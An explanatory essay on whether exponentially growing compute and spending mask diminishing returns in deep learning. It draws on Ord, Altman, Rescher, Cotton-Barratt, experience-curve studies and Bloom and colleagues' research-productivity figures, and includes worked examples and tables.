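# Whether rising investment hides diminishing returns in deep learning

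## Progress per year and progress per unit of input

Deep learning is a way of building software in which a large network of simple, connected units learns a task from examples, without a programmer writing the rules. Developers use it to build today's leading AI systems, including the language models behind chatbots. Over the past decade, both the performance of these systems and the resources behind them have grown quickly. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, a survey of the science for governments, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) put the growth in computing power for the largest models at about fivefold a year. They also warn that developers will need ever-larger investments just to maintain the same rate of improvement.

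Progress per year is how much better the best deep learning system is now than the best one was twelve months ago. Progress per unit of input is the improvement from one more dollar or one more hour of a researcher's time. If spending grows fast enough, a technology can improve by the same amount every year even though each extra dollar buys less improvement than the last. The philosopher Toby Ord thinks this is happening in AI. In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), he finds its progress impressive relative to time but not relative to the resources used.

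### What goes in and what comes out

An input is anything developers use to make progress: money, researchers' time, data or compute. Compute is the number of arithmetic operations a computer performs to train or run a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). During training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs fit the examples. Running a model means using it after training to answer a question or carry out a task.

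Only the cost of reaching the next level of AI bears on whether returns at the frontier are falling. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in *Three Observations* (2025) that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every twelve months. That is the cost of using a level already reached, which can drop steeply while the cost of reaching the next one rises.

Output is the progress itself, which researchers can measure in different ways. They usually use a benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks that yields a score. Scores are convenient, but Bengio and colleagues point out that many models' training data may have included the test questions, in which case a high score partly reflects memorization.

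In economics, a production function is the relation between the quantity of inputs and the quantity of output (Macmillan's textbook module *The Production Function*). Returns diminish when each further unit of input adds less output than the one before. Macmillan's *Production in the Short Run* includes the standard example of a firm that hires more workers without buying more equipment. Each new worker still raises output, but by less than the previous one.

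The example assumes that the equipment stays the same, and in AI a curve of score against compute similarly assumes a fixed set of methods. When researchers find better methods, they move to a different curve, and the old curve cannot be used to predict how often that will happen.

Elasticity measures returns as the percentage change in output for a one per cent change in input. With an elasticity of 0.3, one per cent more compute yields 0.3 per cent more output. A constant elasticity between zero and one means diminishing returns.

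A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every period. Fourfold growth a year turns 1 into 4, then 16, 64 and 256. Such a series soon becomes too large to fit on an ordinary chart, so people plot it on a logarithmic axis, where equal distances represent multiplication by equal factors. The distance from 1 to 10 is the same as the distance from 10 to 100.

Straight lines on two charts can look alike to a reader who skips the axis labels, but their meaning depends on which axis is logarithmic. In Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), Ord compares the usual chart of Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, with the charts that OpenAI published for its model o1. The Moore's law chart has a logarithmic vertical axis, so a straight line means exponential improvement. OpenAI plotted compute on a logarithmic horizontal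 axis and accuracy on contest mathematics problems on a linear vertical axis, so a straight line means that each equal gain in accuracy required multiplying the compute by the same factor.

### Three relations between input and output

"Diminishing returns" covers relationships between input and output that differ greatly in the long run. The table shows three imaginary technologies, each of which starts with an output of 20 from one unit of compute.

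| Compute | Logarithmic: each tenfold adds 10 | Power law: each tenfold doubles the output | Levelling off: each tenfold closes half the gap to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 10 | 30 | 40 | 60 |
| 100 | 40 | 80 | 80 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 160 | 90 |
| 10,000 | 60 | 320 | 95 |

Multiplying the input by a given factor always adds the same amount to output under logarithmic returns, whereas under a power law it multiplies output by another fixed factor. The power law in the table has an elasticity of about 0.3 throughout. The elasticity of the logarithmic technology falls from about 0.22 at an output of 20 to about 0.07 at an output of 60, because the same 10-point gain is a smaller share of a larger total.

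All three technologies have diminishing returns. The step from 1 to 10 units of compute adds 9 units, and the step from 1,000 to 10,000 adds 9,000. The logarithmic technology gains about 1.1 points per extra unit in the first step and 0.0011 in the last. The power law's output grows by a larger amount at each step down the column, but its gain per extra unit still falls from 2.2 points to 0.018.

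Only the levelling technology has a ceiling. Each tenfold increase in compute adds 40 points, then 20, 10 and 5. Exhaustion here means this pattern, in which even multiplying the input yields less and less. Early scores are a poor guide to it. At 100 units of compute, the levelling technology scores 80 and the logarithmic one 40, so an observer with only those two numbers would probably choose the levelling technology, even though its gains are running out.

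The choice of measure can also create a ceiling where the technology has none. Benchmark scores cannot exceed 100 per cent, so any curve of them must flatten at the top. Ord notes that such curves look straight on a logarithmic compute axis between roughly 20 and 80 per cent and form an S-shape over the full range. This flattening comes from the test, so it is not evidence of the similar-looking technology S-curve, in which performance itself rises slowly, then fast, then levels off near a limit. The levelling column above would follow a power law if it recorded the distance from 100 instead of the score, because that distance halves with every tenfold increase in compute.

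### A score that gains six points every year

Suppose that a benchmark score follows the logarithmic relation, with 10 more points for each tenfold increase in compute, and that developers use four times as much compute each year. Fourfold is close to the real rate: Ord cites an estimate of about 4x a year from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends. If *C* is compute, the score is

score = starting score + 10 × log₁₀(*C*)

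and a year of fourfold growth adds 10 × log₁₀(4), or about 6 points. The starting level of compute drops out of the sum, and so the gain is the same in every year.

| Year | Compute, start to end | Extra units | Points gained | Points per extra unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 4 | 3 | 6 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 4 to 16 | 12 | 6 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 16 to 64 | 48 | 6 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 64 to 256 | 192 | 6 | 0.031 |
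| 5 | 256 to 1,024 | 768 | 6 | 0.0078 |

The yearly 6-point gain took 3 extra units of compute in year one and 768 in year five, so the return per unit fell 256-fold. A chart of the score by year is still a straight line, and readers can't detect the fall from it because it doesn't show compute.

### Four premises and two conclusions

The case for pessimism about deep learning starts from a situation like this one. Written out, it has four premises:

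1. Each further unit of input buys less progress than the one before.
2. The pace has held up because the input has grown by a large factor every year.
3. The input cannot go on growing that fast for long.
4. Falling returns of this kind mark a technology near its limit.

Writers draw two conclusions from these premises, often without separating them. The first, that progress will slow, requires only premises 1 to 3. In the example, if compute doubled in year six instead of quadrupling, the score would rise by 3 points instead of 6, even though the technology had not changed. If someone found the money to resume fourfold growth, the score would again rise by 6 points a year. The second conclusion, that deep learning is nearly exhausted, requires premise 4, and evidence about budgets cannot establish it without that premise.

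People agree to a surprising extent that returns per unit of input are falling. Even Altman, who has strong reasons to be optimistic, writes in *Three Observations* that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. The worked example uses the same relation, which Altman presents as good news.

One objection to the claim of diminishing returns is that it depends on how output is measured. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) look at tasks made of many steps, where a single mistake spoils the result. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, it completes *t* steps with probability *p* to the power *t*. The length of task it completes half the time is then ln(0.5)/ln(*p*). At 99 per cent accuracy per step that is about 69 steps, at 99.5 per cent about 138, and at 99.75 per cent about 277. Each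 gain in accuracy is half the size of the one before but still doubles the task length, so progress that is slowing in terms of accuracy is exponential in terms of task length.

The formula assumes, for simplicity, that accuracy stays constant through a task and that models never correct themselves, so Sinha and colleagues also ran an experiment. They gave models a dictionary that paired words with numbers, named one word per turn, and asked for a running total. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first step, but the larger ones kept the total correct for many more turns. The benefit of size did not appear to shrink as models grew. Contrary to the formula's assumption, accuracy per step fell as the task went on, partly because models made more mistakes when their context contained their own earlier mistakes.

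This toy task was tested on at most four model sizes per family, which the researchers considered too few to fit a general law. The result shows that the claim "returns are falling" is incomplete unless it specifies the output, but not that task length is generally exempt from diminishing returns.

Altman and Ord disagree about whether input can keep growing. Altman sees no reason for exponentially increasing investment to stop in the near future, because he thinks each equal step in intelligence is worth far more than the last. He offers no data for this claim, which is about customers and economies rather than models. If the claim is right, financial returns could rise for some time while technical returns fall, and Ord also allows for this possibility. But Ord doubts that the growth in input can last. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, an online discussion of his essays in February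 2026, he wrote that the gains come from exponentially increasing inputs and are therefore limited in time. He expected "appreciable slowing in 2027+".

Better methods and hardware also drive progress, alongside rising spending. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series*, a reply to Ord on the forum LessWrong, gives rough estimates of both. Better methods cut the compute needed for a given result about threefold a year, and better hardware gives about 1.4 times as much compute for the same money. Together they multiply effective compute by 4.2 a year, even if AI investment stops growing as a share of the economy. In the worked example, that would add about 6 points a year. If compute kept growing fourfold a year, as it has been, that growth and better methods would together add nearly 11. An end to the spending boom would therefore slow progress markedly but not stop it.

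Even that may be too hopeful, since it assumes that researchers would keep finding better methods at the old rate on flat budgets. They need computers to find and test those methods, and Bengio and colleagues report that most of AI companies' spending on compute goes to research and development.

Falling returns do not show that a limit is near. In the logarithmic column above, returns per unit of compute fall from the first step, dropping tenfold with every tenfold increase in compute, even though total progress in that column can grow without limit.

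Ord observes that costs which rise exponentially for equal gains are typical of brute force, and that computer scientists often take them as a sign that an approach is intractable. He adds in the discussion thread that growing inputs may be hiding fundamental deficiencies in the learning algorithms. These are criticisms of the method's efficiency, and an inefficient method can keep working as long as somebody pays for it. Ord takes the inefficiency as a hint that a much better method may exist.

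Official forecasts also mix progress per year with progress per unit of input. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich countries, drew up scenarios for 2030 for the *International AI Safety Report*. In one scenario progress slows, and in another it stalls because existing approaches "hit fundamental limits". Yet the possible causes listed for the stall include a significant drop in investment, which can stop progress in a technology that is nowhere near a limit, just as it would stop the score from rising in the worked example.

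One can tell whether rising investment hides diminishing returns by comparing how much the same proportional increase in input improves results at different times, on a measure with no upper limit. If a tenfold increase in compute added 10 points five years ago and still adds 10, the technology is expensive but still has room to improve. If the gain has fallen from 40 points to 5, more money will not help much.

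## How exponentially growing input turns falling returns into steady progress

In the worked example, the score rose six points a year because compute quadrupled every year. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher described the same arithmetic for all of natural science in *Scientific Progress* (1978). He observed that first-rate discoveries came at a roughly constant rate while the resources behind them grew exponentially. He inferred from this that discoveries rise with the logarithm of resources.

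### Rescher's law of logarithmic returns

Rescher restated the argument with figures in *Epistemology* (2003). The number of American scientists grew by about 6 per cent a year for most of the twentieth century, doubling roughly every twelve years. The printed literature of science grew by about 5 per cent a year for two centuries. The British Isles had eleven physics laboratories in the early 1870s and more than three hundred by the mid-1930s. To measure output, Rescher looked at the size of encyclopedias and general textbooks, the number of branches into which scientists divide their subjects, and honours such as Nobel Prizes and academy memberships. He judged that progress had been fairly constant from year to year by all these measures.

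Some of these measures could hardly have shown rapid growth. The Nobel committees award at most one prize a year in each field, however many discoveries scientists make, and a textbook can't be much longer than a student has time to read.

Rescher also gave a reason for the logarithm. He distinguished information, which is everything scientists record, from knowledge, which is the part that matters. In his account a new finding matters in proportion to how much it adds to the existing stock, so adding 10 items to 100 counts for as much as adding 1,000 items to 10,000. The sum of such proportional gains is a logarithm:

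*K* = log(*I*)

Here *I* is the amount of information and *K* is the amount of knowledge. If spending grows exponentially and information grows in proportion to it, the logarithm of information rises by the same amount every year.

Most of this derivation's conclusion follows from how it defines what matters. Rescher's other explanation, based on equipment, is more informative. Once scientists have made the important findings that one generation of instruments allows, they need higher voltages, more extreme temperatures or finer measurements, and each new level costs far more than the last. That is plausible for particle physics but less so for fields that need little equipment.

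Whether discoveries arrive at a constant rate also depends on how important a result must be to count as one. By Rescher's estimates, the literature doubles about every 15 years and important results perhaps every 30, while only the most fundamental insights arrive at a constant rate. If the literature stands for the input, a doubling time of 30 years means that output doubles whenever input quadruples. Under this square-root law (a power law with an elasticity of 0.5), the number of results per year keeps rising. Rescher confuses this law with the logarithmic one when he writes that doubling knowledge takes four times the information. In his table, knowledge doubles from 2 units to 4 only when information grows a hundredfold.

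A critic in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, writing about a later book in which Rescher developed these ideas, doubts that anyone can measure the importance of findings this way. Rescher treats frequent citation as a sign of importance, but authors may cite someone they consider a charlatan at length to discredit him. The critic also worries that Rescher's conception of knowledge shifts from one law to the next.

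Rescher expected resources for science to level off, because they cannot grow exponentially for ever. Under his law, if spending is constant, information grows in proportion to time *t*, knowledge grows with log(*t*), and the pace of discovery falls as 1/*t*. In the 1978 book, he called this "logarithmic retardation" (quoted in the review article *Peirce and Rescher on Scientific Progress and Economy of Research*, 1981). He thought people would one day regard the five centuries after about 1650 as a finite age of explosive science, comparable to the Bronze Age.

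He thought there would always be new phenomena to discover, and that the limit was what societies could afford. He therefore reached the first of the two conclusions people draw about deep learning, that progress will slow, and rejected the second, that the subject is nearly exhausted. But one of his analogies fits the second conclusion better. He compared research to pumping air out of a vessel, where the first 90 per cent comes out easily, the next 9 per cent takes as much effort again, and so does the next 0.9 per cent. A vessel contains a fixed amount of air, so the total removed levels off instead of growing logarithmically.

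In *Rescher's Principle of Decreasing Marginal Returns of Scientific Research*, Wagner-Döbler (2001) tested the law on bibliographic data from nineteenth-century mathematics and physics. He measured input by the number of people in a discipline and output by the number of first-rate contributors. A logarithm fitted both disciplines except in their early phases, when a square root seemed to fit better. Even in the later phases the relation fluctuated strongly, which he took as a sign that science advances in cycles.

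The early phases matter for any young field. Under a square-root law, a workforce that doubles every 12 years doubles its output every 24, so returns per person fall while the field speeds up. Returns also depended on the choice of output, and Wagner-Döbler found constant or even increasing returns for new formulas, theorems and axioms in mathematics. His results support Rescher's law for mature disciplines and high-quality work, but only as an average over the cycles.

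### Deriving the logarithm from the cost of problems

Rescher inferred a logarithmic law from the history of science. *The law of logarithmic returns* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) derives the same law from a model of how hard problems are. Owen Cotton-Barratt was writing about how to choose between areas of research for the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford. He found Rescher's work only after he had made the prediction and knew what to search for.

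The derivation is in a companion post by Cotton-Barratt, *Areas of endeavour*. It describes a field as a collection of separate problems, each with a cost and a benefit, and makes three assumptions:

- The costs spread fairly evenly over several orders of magnitude, so that about as many problems cost between 10 and 100 units of work as between 100 and 1,000.
- Hard problems are not systematically more valuable, or less valuable, than easy ones.
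- No single solution is worth far more than all the others.

Suppose ten problems take 1 unit of work each, ten take 10, ten take 100 and ten take 1,000, and researchers solve the easiest first. The first ten take 10 units in total, and the following groups take 100, 1,000 and 10,000. Each group yields ten solutions but takes ten times as much work as the group before, so the number of problems solved grows roughly with the logarithm of the total work.

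Researchers do not know in advance which problems are easiest, so Cotton-Barratt also considered other orders in which they might tackle problems. With perfect knowledge, they would start with the problems that offer the most benefit per unit of work, and returns would still be roughly logarithmic over a central range. With no knowledge, they might work on every problem at once. He modelled this case with 100 problems of equal benefit, each 5 per cent harder than the one before. Under a logarithmic law, the return on an extra unit of work should halve between 1,000 and 2,000 units of total work, but in the model it fell by a factor of only about 1.4. With 200 problems, which span a wider range of difficulty, it fell by a factor of 1.9, close to the expected 2.

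In the model, returns were better than logarithmic because researchers who solved some problems could concentrate on the few that remained. Cotton-Barratt suspects this is an artefact, since work in a real field usually raises more questions than it answers.

The best-known consequence of the law is that output rises linearly over time when resources grow exponentially, as in the worked example. Cotton-Barratt calls this the linear-output corollary. The condition is easy to meet, because any field that receives a fixed share of an exponentially growing economy meets it.

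Cotton-Barratt's main example is medicine. The total number of new drugs approved in the United States has grown roughly linearly, even though the resources spent on finding drugs have grown exponentially. The law would produce this pattern, but he notes that it is unclear whether the pattern comes entirely from companies having found the easy drugs first. Stricter approval rules, for example, could raise the cost of each drug even if good candidates were as easy to find as ever.

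He also shows how to estimate returns from the observed pace of progress. Suppose that spending on medical research grows by 3 per cent a year and that this research adds six months to healthy life expectancy every decade. Each 3 per cent increase in spending then buys 0.6 months, so doubling spending would buy about 14 months, whatever the initial budget.

Cotton-Barratt expects the law to fail at both ends of a field's life. Early returns may be higher than logarithmic, as Wagner-Döbler found, and late returns may be lower. He counts it as an advantage that one can use the law without knowing how far along a field is, but this is a serious weakness when judging whether a field is nearly exhausted. In the example with forty problems, returns look logarithmic until researchers have done 11,110 units of work. If there are another ten problems that take 10,000 units each, the pattern continues.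 If there are none, progress stops. A long run of logarithmic returns therefore doesn't show whether a field has far to go or is about to finish.

### From a logarithm to exponential improvement

Rescher's version of steady progress is a constant number of discoveries per year. Engineers are more used to a constant percentage improvement per year, as in Moore's law. The two are compatible if each discovery improves a technology by a percentage. The blog essay *Is Science Slowing Down?* (Slate Star Codex, 2018) treats each discovery about chips as a percentage change in transistor size. If one breakthrough halves a product's cost and a second, independent one halves it again, the cost falls to a quarter. A constant number of such breakthroughs per year makes the cost fall exponentially.

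Cotton-Barratt uses this reasoning to explain the experience curve, also known as Wright's law after a 1936 study of aeroplanes. For many products, the cost of a unit falls by a fixed percentage every time cumulative production, the number of units ever made, doubles. He assumes that manufacturers learn by producing, so that the resources that go into learning grow in proportion to production. If breakthroughs then rise with the logarithm of those resources, and each breakthrough multiplies the cost by some fraction, the cost is a power law in cumulative production:

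cost = *a* × *Q*^(−*b*)

*Q* is cumulative production, *a* is a constant, and *b* is the elasticity: one per cent more cumulative production lowers the cost by about *b* per cent. Now let cumulative production grow exponentially at a rate *r*, so that *Q* is proportional to e^(*rt*). Substituting this into the formula gives

cost = constant × e^(−*brt*)

The cost thus falls exponentially over time, at the rate *b* × *r*. Sahal pointed this out in 1979, and the relation is now called Sahal's identity. It means that a steady exponential improvement can look like a law about time even if it comes entirely from diminishing returns to production. With *b* at 0.38, for example, each doubling of cumulative production lowers the cost by about 23 per cent. Each doubling takes twice as many units as the one before, but when production grows exponentially, it takes the same amount of time.

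*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) checked the identity on 51 products and technologies, from chemicals and beer to computer memory. For each one, the paper estimated the yearly fall in cost, the growth of cumulative production and the elasticity. If the identity holds, the fall in cost divided by the growth of cumulative production should equal the elasticity. The table gives four of these cases, with yearly changes in natural logarithms and the signs reversed so that a fall in cost is positive.

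| Technology | Yearly fall in cost | Yearly growth of cumulative production | Fall divided by growth | Elasticity estimated directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 0.498 | 0.582 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Computer memory (DRAM) | 0.446 | 0.634 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Solar panels | 0.121 | 0.318 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Wind turbines | 0.038 | 0.357 | 0.11 | 0.07 |

The two right-hand columns agree closely for the first three technologies and less well for wind turbines, whose production grew much more unevenly. The identity held well across the whole set. But the sample is not representative, because the data came from published studies of experience curves, and researchers may be more likely to publish a curve that fits.

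### Why steady growth makes time and effort hard to separate

The identity follows from arithmetic whenever both trends are steady, so the close agreement in the table does not show that production lowers costs. Costs might fall because of research unrelated to production. Falling costs could also increase production, since a cheaper product usually sells more.

Lafond and colleagues tested the two explanations by forecasting costs. Their Moore's law model assumed that costs fall by a constant percentage each year, while their Wright's law model assumed that costs depend on cumulative production. They fitted each model to short stretches of past data, forecast costs for the following years, and compared the forecasts with the actual costs. The Wright's law model had an advantage because they gave it the true production figures for the forecast years, but it was only slightly more accurate.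 When one model made a large error, the other usually made a similar one.

Estimating the effect of production on cost requires periods in which production grew quickly and others in which it grew slowly. If cumulative production grows by the same percentage every year, the two models become the same equation, and no amount of data can distinguish them.

Real production fluctuates, but adding up all past units smooths out the fluctuations. For primary aluminium, annual growth in production varied about six times as much as annual growth in the cumulative total. Wright's law uses the cumulative total, so there is little variation to learn from even when production has fluctuated a lot.

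The two models would give different predictions if the growth rate of the input changed. If production stopped growing, costs would keep falling at the old pace under the time-based model but would fall more and more slowly under the production-based one. Berleant, Kodali and colleagues (2021), in *Moore's law, Wright's law and the Countdown to Exponential Space*, found such a difference when they fitted both models to the working lives of satellites. The yearly number of satellites in their data rose quickly and then levelled off. Both curves keep rising after that, but the time-based one rises faster. The data cannot yet show which model is right, partly because they leave out satellites still in orbit, including many that no longer work.

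Some evidence suggests that effort does not explain all progress. Lafond and colleagues cite work by Magee and others on technologies whose costs fell exponentially even though experience, measured by patents per year, did not grow exponentially. Such cases suggest that some progress comes from outside a field, for instance from better materials or computers developed elsewhere, and would continue if the field's own budget stopped growing.

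The same difficulty affects AI. As long as compute grows about fourfold every year, a chart of capabilities by year has the same shape as a chart of capabilities by the logarithm of compute. Neither chart can show how much of the progress would continue if compute stopped growing.

### What happens when the input stops growing

If returns are logarithmic, output equals *k* × ln(*E*), where *E* is the total effort so far and *k* is a constant. The pace of progress is then *k* × *F*/*E*, where *F* is the effort per year, so it is proportional to the current year's share of all effort to date.

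While effort grows exponentially at a rate *n*, the total settles at *E* = *F*/*n*, and the pace is constant at *k* × *n*. Now freeze the yearly effort at *F*. After *t* years the total has grown to

*E* = *F*/*n* + *F* × *t* = (*F*/*n*) × (1 + *nt*)

and the pace has become

*k* × *F*/*E* = *k* × *n* / (1 + *nt*)

So the new pace is the old pace divided by (1 + *nt*), and it falls to half the old pace after 1/*n* years. Rescher's 1/*t* is the long-run form of this result. It leaves out the effort accumulated before the freeze, which makes the slowdown more gradual in the first years.

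If effort had grown by 6.8 per cent a year, about the rate economists estimate for research on computer chips, the pace would halve in about 15 years. For fourfold yearly growth, *n* is the natural logarithm of 4, or about 1.39, and the pace would halve in about nine months.

| Years after the freeze | Pace if effort had grown 6.8% a year | Pace if effort had grown fourfold a year |
|---|---|---|
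| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 94% | 42% |
| 2 | 88% | 27% |
| 5 | 75% | 13% |
| 10 | 60% | 7% |
| 20 | 42% | 3% |

The difference comes from how much of the total effort is recent. When effort quadruples every year, three-quarters of the total comes from the last twelve months. Another year of effort at its current level therefore more than doubles the total, and each later year adds a much smaller share. At 6.8 per cent growth, the last twelve months account for about 7 per cent of the total, so another year at the current level barely changes the share that each year adds. When growth ends, a field that has relied on very fast growth therefore slows much sooner than a slow-growing one, even if returns in both follow the same law.

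The score in the worked example rose by 6 points a year, or 30 in five years. If the score depended on cumulative compute, freezing annual compute would limit its gain over the next five years to 9 points.

The formula also applies to technologies that follow an experience curve, but for them it describes the decline in the yearly percentage improvement. If the cost of solar panels depended only on cumulative production, which grew at a rate of 0.318 per year, the yearly percentage drop in cost would halve about three years after annual production levelled off.

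All of this assumes that past effort keeps contributing. The assumption fits research on methods, because a discovered method remains available to everyone who knows of it. It fits model training less well, because the compute used to train earlier, separate models does not add to the scale of a new model's training. If output depends only on the size of the latest training run, progress from scale stops as soon as that size stops growing, though better methods could still improve the models.

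Past growth cannot show which assumption is right for AI as a whole. When the size of the largest run quadruples every year, so does the total compute of all runs to date, and both assumptions yield the same straight line. They would give different results if growth slowed, even without a complete freeze. A slowdown from fourfold to twofold growth a year would immediately halve the pace of progress from scale if only the latest run counts. If cumulative compute counts, the pace would fall to about two-thirds of its old level in the first year and approach one-half over the following years.

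## The measured decline in research productivity, and the dispute over it

The figure of 6.8 per cent a year for the growth of research on computer chips comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* by Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017). Many theories of economic growth assume that a fixed number of researchers can improve a technology by the same percentage every year. The economists tested this assumption on chips, crops, medicine, individual firms and the American economy as a whole. Almost everywhere, the same percentage improvement took more and more research. They published the final version of the paper in 2020, and economists and bloggers still argue about what it shows.

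### How the economists measure research productivity

Research productivity is the growth rate of a technology's performance divided by the research effort that produced it. For chips, the growth rate is the yearly percentage increase in the number of transistors on a chip. Bloom and colleagues measure effort by dividing spending on research and development (R&D) by the average income of American men with a university degree. This gives the number of people the money could hire at that income, which they call the effective number of researchers.

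They divide R&D spending by a wage because salaries rise as an economy grows. Clancy's review for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, gives the example of an industry that spends $20 million on R&D in 1950, when a scientist earns $20,000, and $80 million in 2000, when a scientist earns $80,000. Spending has quadrupled, but the effective number of researchers is 1,000 in both years. The method also partly adjusts for talent. If firms hire the best people first and pay later recruits less, the later recruits add less to spending and so count for less.

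To describe how research productivity changes, economists use an idea production function, an equation that gives the rate of technical progress from research effort and the level already reached:

growth rate of *A* = α × *S*^λ × *A*^(−β)

*A* is the level of the technology, *S* is the effective number of researchers and α is a constant. The exponent λ accounts for researchers repeating each other's work. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the growth rate if λ is 1, but raises it by only 41 per cent if λ is 0.5.

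The exponent β describes how much harder ideas become to find as the technology advances. If β is zero, ideas get no harder to find, and a fixed number of researchers can sustain exponential growth forever. If β is 1, the same number of researchers produces half the growth rate once the technology is twice as good.

When *A* and *S* both grow steadily, rising effort exactly offsets the growing difficulty, and the equation reduces to

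growth rate of *A* = (λ/β) × growth rate of *S*

The ratio λ/β, written *r*, measures the returns to research effort. For chips it is about 5, because the number of transistors grew by 35 per cent a year while research effort grew by 6.8 per cent. For the American economy as a whole it is about 0.3. If effort stops growing and λ is 1, the equation gives the same gradual slowdown as the freeze formula in the previous section.

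Steady trends determine *r* but not λ and β separately. A λ of 1 with a β of 0.2 fits the history of chips as well as a λ of 0.5 with a β of 0.1. But if the number of researchers suddenly doubled, the pace would immediately double with the first pair and rise by 41 per cent with the second.

Bloom and colleagues set λ to 1 in their main results, partly because economists don't agree on its value. When they tried 0.75 as a check, the yearly fall in research productivity shrank from 6.8 to 5.1 per cent for chips and from 5.3 to 4.1 per cent for the whole economy. Duplicated effort could therefore account for part of the decline, but most of the decline remains when λ is 0.75.

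### Moore's law from 1971 to 2014

Moore's law is the case with the clearest measure of output. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, or 35 per cent growth a year, and Bloom and colleagues treat this rate as constant from 1971. For the input, they added up the R&D spending of 30 chip companies and 11 makers of chip-manufacturing equipment worldwide. They included early leaders that few people remember, such as Fairchild, because leaving them out would have understated early spending and exaggerated its growth.

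Research effort rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. Since the growth rate of the output is constant by assumption, research productivity must have fallen 18-fold, halving about every ten years. Any uncertainty about the size of the fall is therefore uncertainty about spending, and the economists tried several ways of counting it:

| Whose R&D counts | Fall in research productivity, 1971–2014 |
|---|---|
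| Each firm's R&D, weighted by the share of its patents that concern semiconductors | 8-fold |
| The same, with conglomerates and makers of memory and other specialised chips at half weight | 11-fold |
| Main estimate | 18-fold |
| All R&D of chip firms, with conglomerates and makers of specialised chips at half weight | 26-fold |
| Intel only | 347-fold |
| Intel and AMD | 352-fold |

The two largest figures are poor estimates for the industry. Intel was a small company in 1971, with 0.4 per cent of the industry's R&D, so its spending could grow far more than the industry's. But even an eightfold fall is incompatible with constant research productivity.

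Despite these numbers, diminishing returns in chips are unusually mild. Research productivity falls at β times the growth rate of the technology, so β for chips is about 7/35, or 0.2. For the whole economy, where research productivity falls by about 5 per cent a year and the technology improves by only about 1.5 per cent, β is more than 3. Research productivity in chips fell quickly because companies increased their research effort quickly. Bloom and colleagues suggest that they did so because better chips are useful almost everywhere, which made the extra research worth its rising cost.

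Inputs to deep learning have grown much faster than they ever did for chips, so a steep fall in the return per unit of input may reflect the rapid growth in investment more than any weakness in the technology.

The value of β also depends on the choice of measure. If engineers measured the width of a transistor instead of the number of transistors that fit on a chip, they would find about half the rate of improvement, because halving the width lets four times as many fit. Research productivity would still fall by 6.8 per cent a year, but β would be 0.4 instead of 0.2.

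### Crops, medicine, firms and the whole economy

The same method gave falling research productivity in most other cases, though by very different amounts. These are some of the results:

| Case | Period | Research effort | Research productivity | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corn, seed research only | 1969–2009 | up 23-fold | down 52-fold | 7.2 |
| Wheat, seed research only | 1969–2009 | up 6-fold | down 12-fold | 6.8 |
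| Cotton, including crop protection | 1969–2009 | up 1.7-fold | up 1.7-fold | −0.9 |
| New drugs | 1970–2015 | up 9-fold | down 5-fold | – |
| Breast cancer, clinical trials | 1975–2006 | up 16-fold | down 23-fold | – |
| Sales of 469 listed firms | three decades | up 4-fold | down 9-fold | 1.1 |
| US economy | 1930s–2000s | up 23-fold | down 41-fold | 3.4 |

The yields of the four crops in the study roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015, growing by about 1.5 per cent a year. Research on better seeds grew much faster for all four. When the count also includes research on pesticides and other crop protection, research still grew much faster than yields for every crop except cotton.

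Life expectancy in the United States has risen by about 1.8 years per decade since 1950 rather than exponentially, so for cancer and heart disease Bloom and colleagues count the years of life saved instead of a growth rate. They measure effort by the number of scientific papers or clinical trials on each disease. Between 1985 and 2006, the gain from each published cancer trial fell from more than eight years of life per 100,000 people to just over one. But it had risen between 1975 and the mid-1980s, which fits the finding in the previous section that young fields can have better returns than mature ones.

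The medical results also depend on how effort is measured. For all cancers together, research productivity fell 4.8-fold if effort means clinical trials, but only 1.2-fold if it means all publications. Publications are an awkward measure of effort because other studies count them as an output.

The economists compared firms' R&D with the growth of their sales, employment and stock-market value. On every measure, research productivity fell at the average firm, although it rose at about one in eight of the 469 firms whose sales they could follow for three decades. Clancy reports similar results for Germany and China but warns that many things besides research affect a firm's profits. A company that enters a larger market, for example, may earn more with the same technology.

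For the whole economy, the measure of research output is growth in total factor productivity, the amount produced from given quantities of labour and capital. Research productivity has fallen 41-fold since the 1930s. Research effort rose 23-fold, and slower growth accounts for the remaining factor of less than two. At this rate of decline, the United States must double its research effort every 13 years to keep growth constant.

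### Percentages or absolute amounts

Research productivity in chips rose if we count the transistors added each year instead of the percentage increase. Doubling every two years from 1971 to 2014 multiplies the number of transistors on a chip by about three million. The number added each year grew by the same factor, while research effort grew 18-fold, so each researcher in 2014 added more than 150,000 times as many transistors as a researcher in 1971.

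Clancy finds that much of the dispute depends on whether progress is measured in percentage or absolute terms. In a simplified example about corn, he assumes that American agricultural research effort was roughly constant between 1980 and 2008. Yields rose by about 1.5 bushels per acre every year, starting from roughly 100, so their growth rate slowed from 1.5 to about 1 per cent. By Bloom and colleagues' definition, ideas became harder to find. Their critics reply that the same effort produced the same number of extra bushels each year.

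Michael Webb, one of the four economists, defended the percentage measure at a conference that Slate Star Codex describes. He used the previous section's argument that each discovery improves a chip by a fixed percentage, however many transistors it already has. That argument is good for chips but less convincing for corn, where nobody has shown that a discovery adds a fixed percentage to the harvest rather than a fixed number of bushels.

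The economists concede that a more accurate title might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" For chips, then, returns are diminishing if we measure progress by percentage improvement, but not if we measure it by transistor counts.

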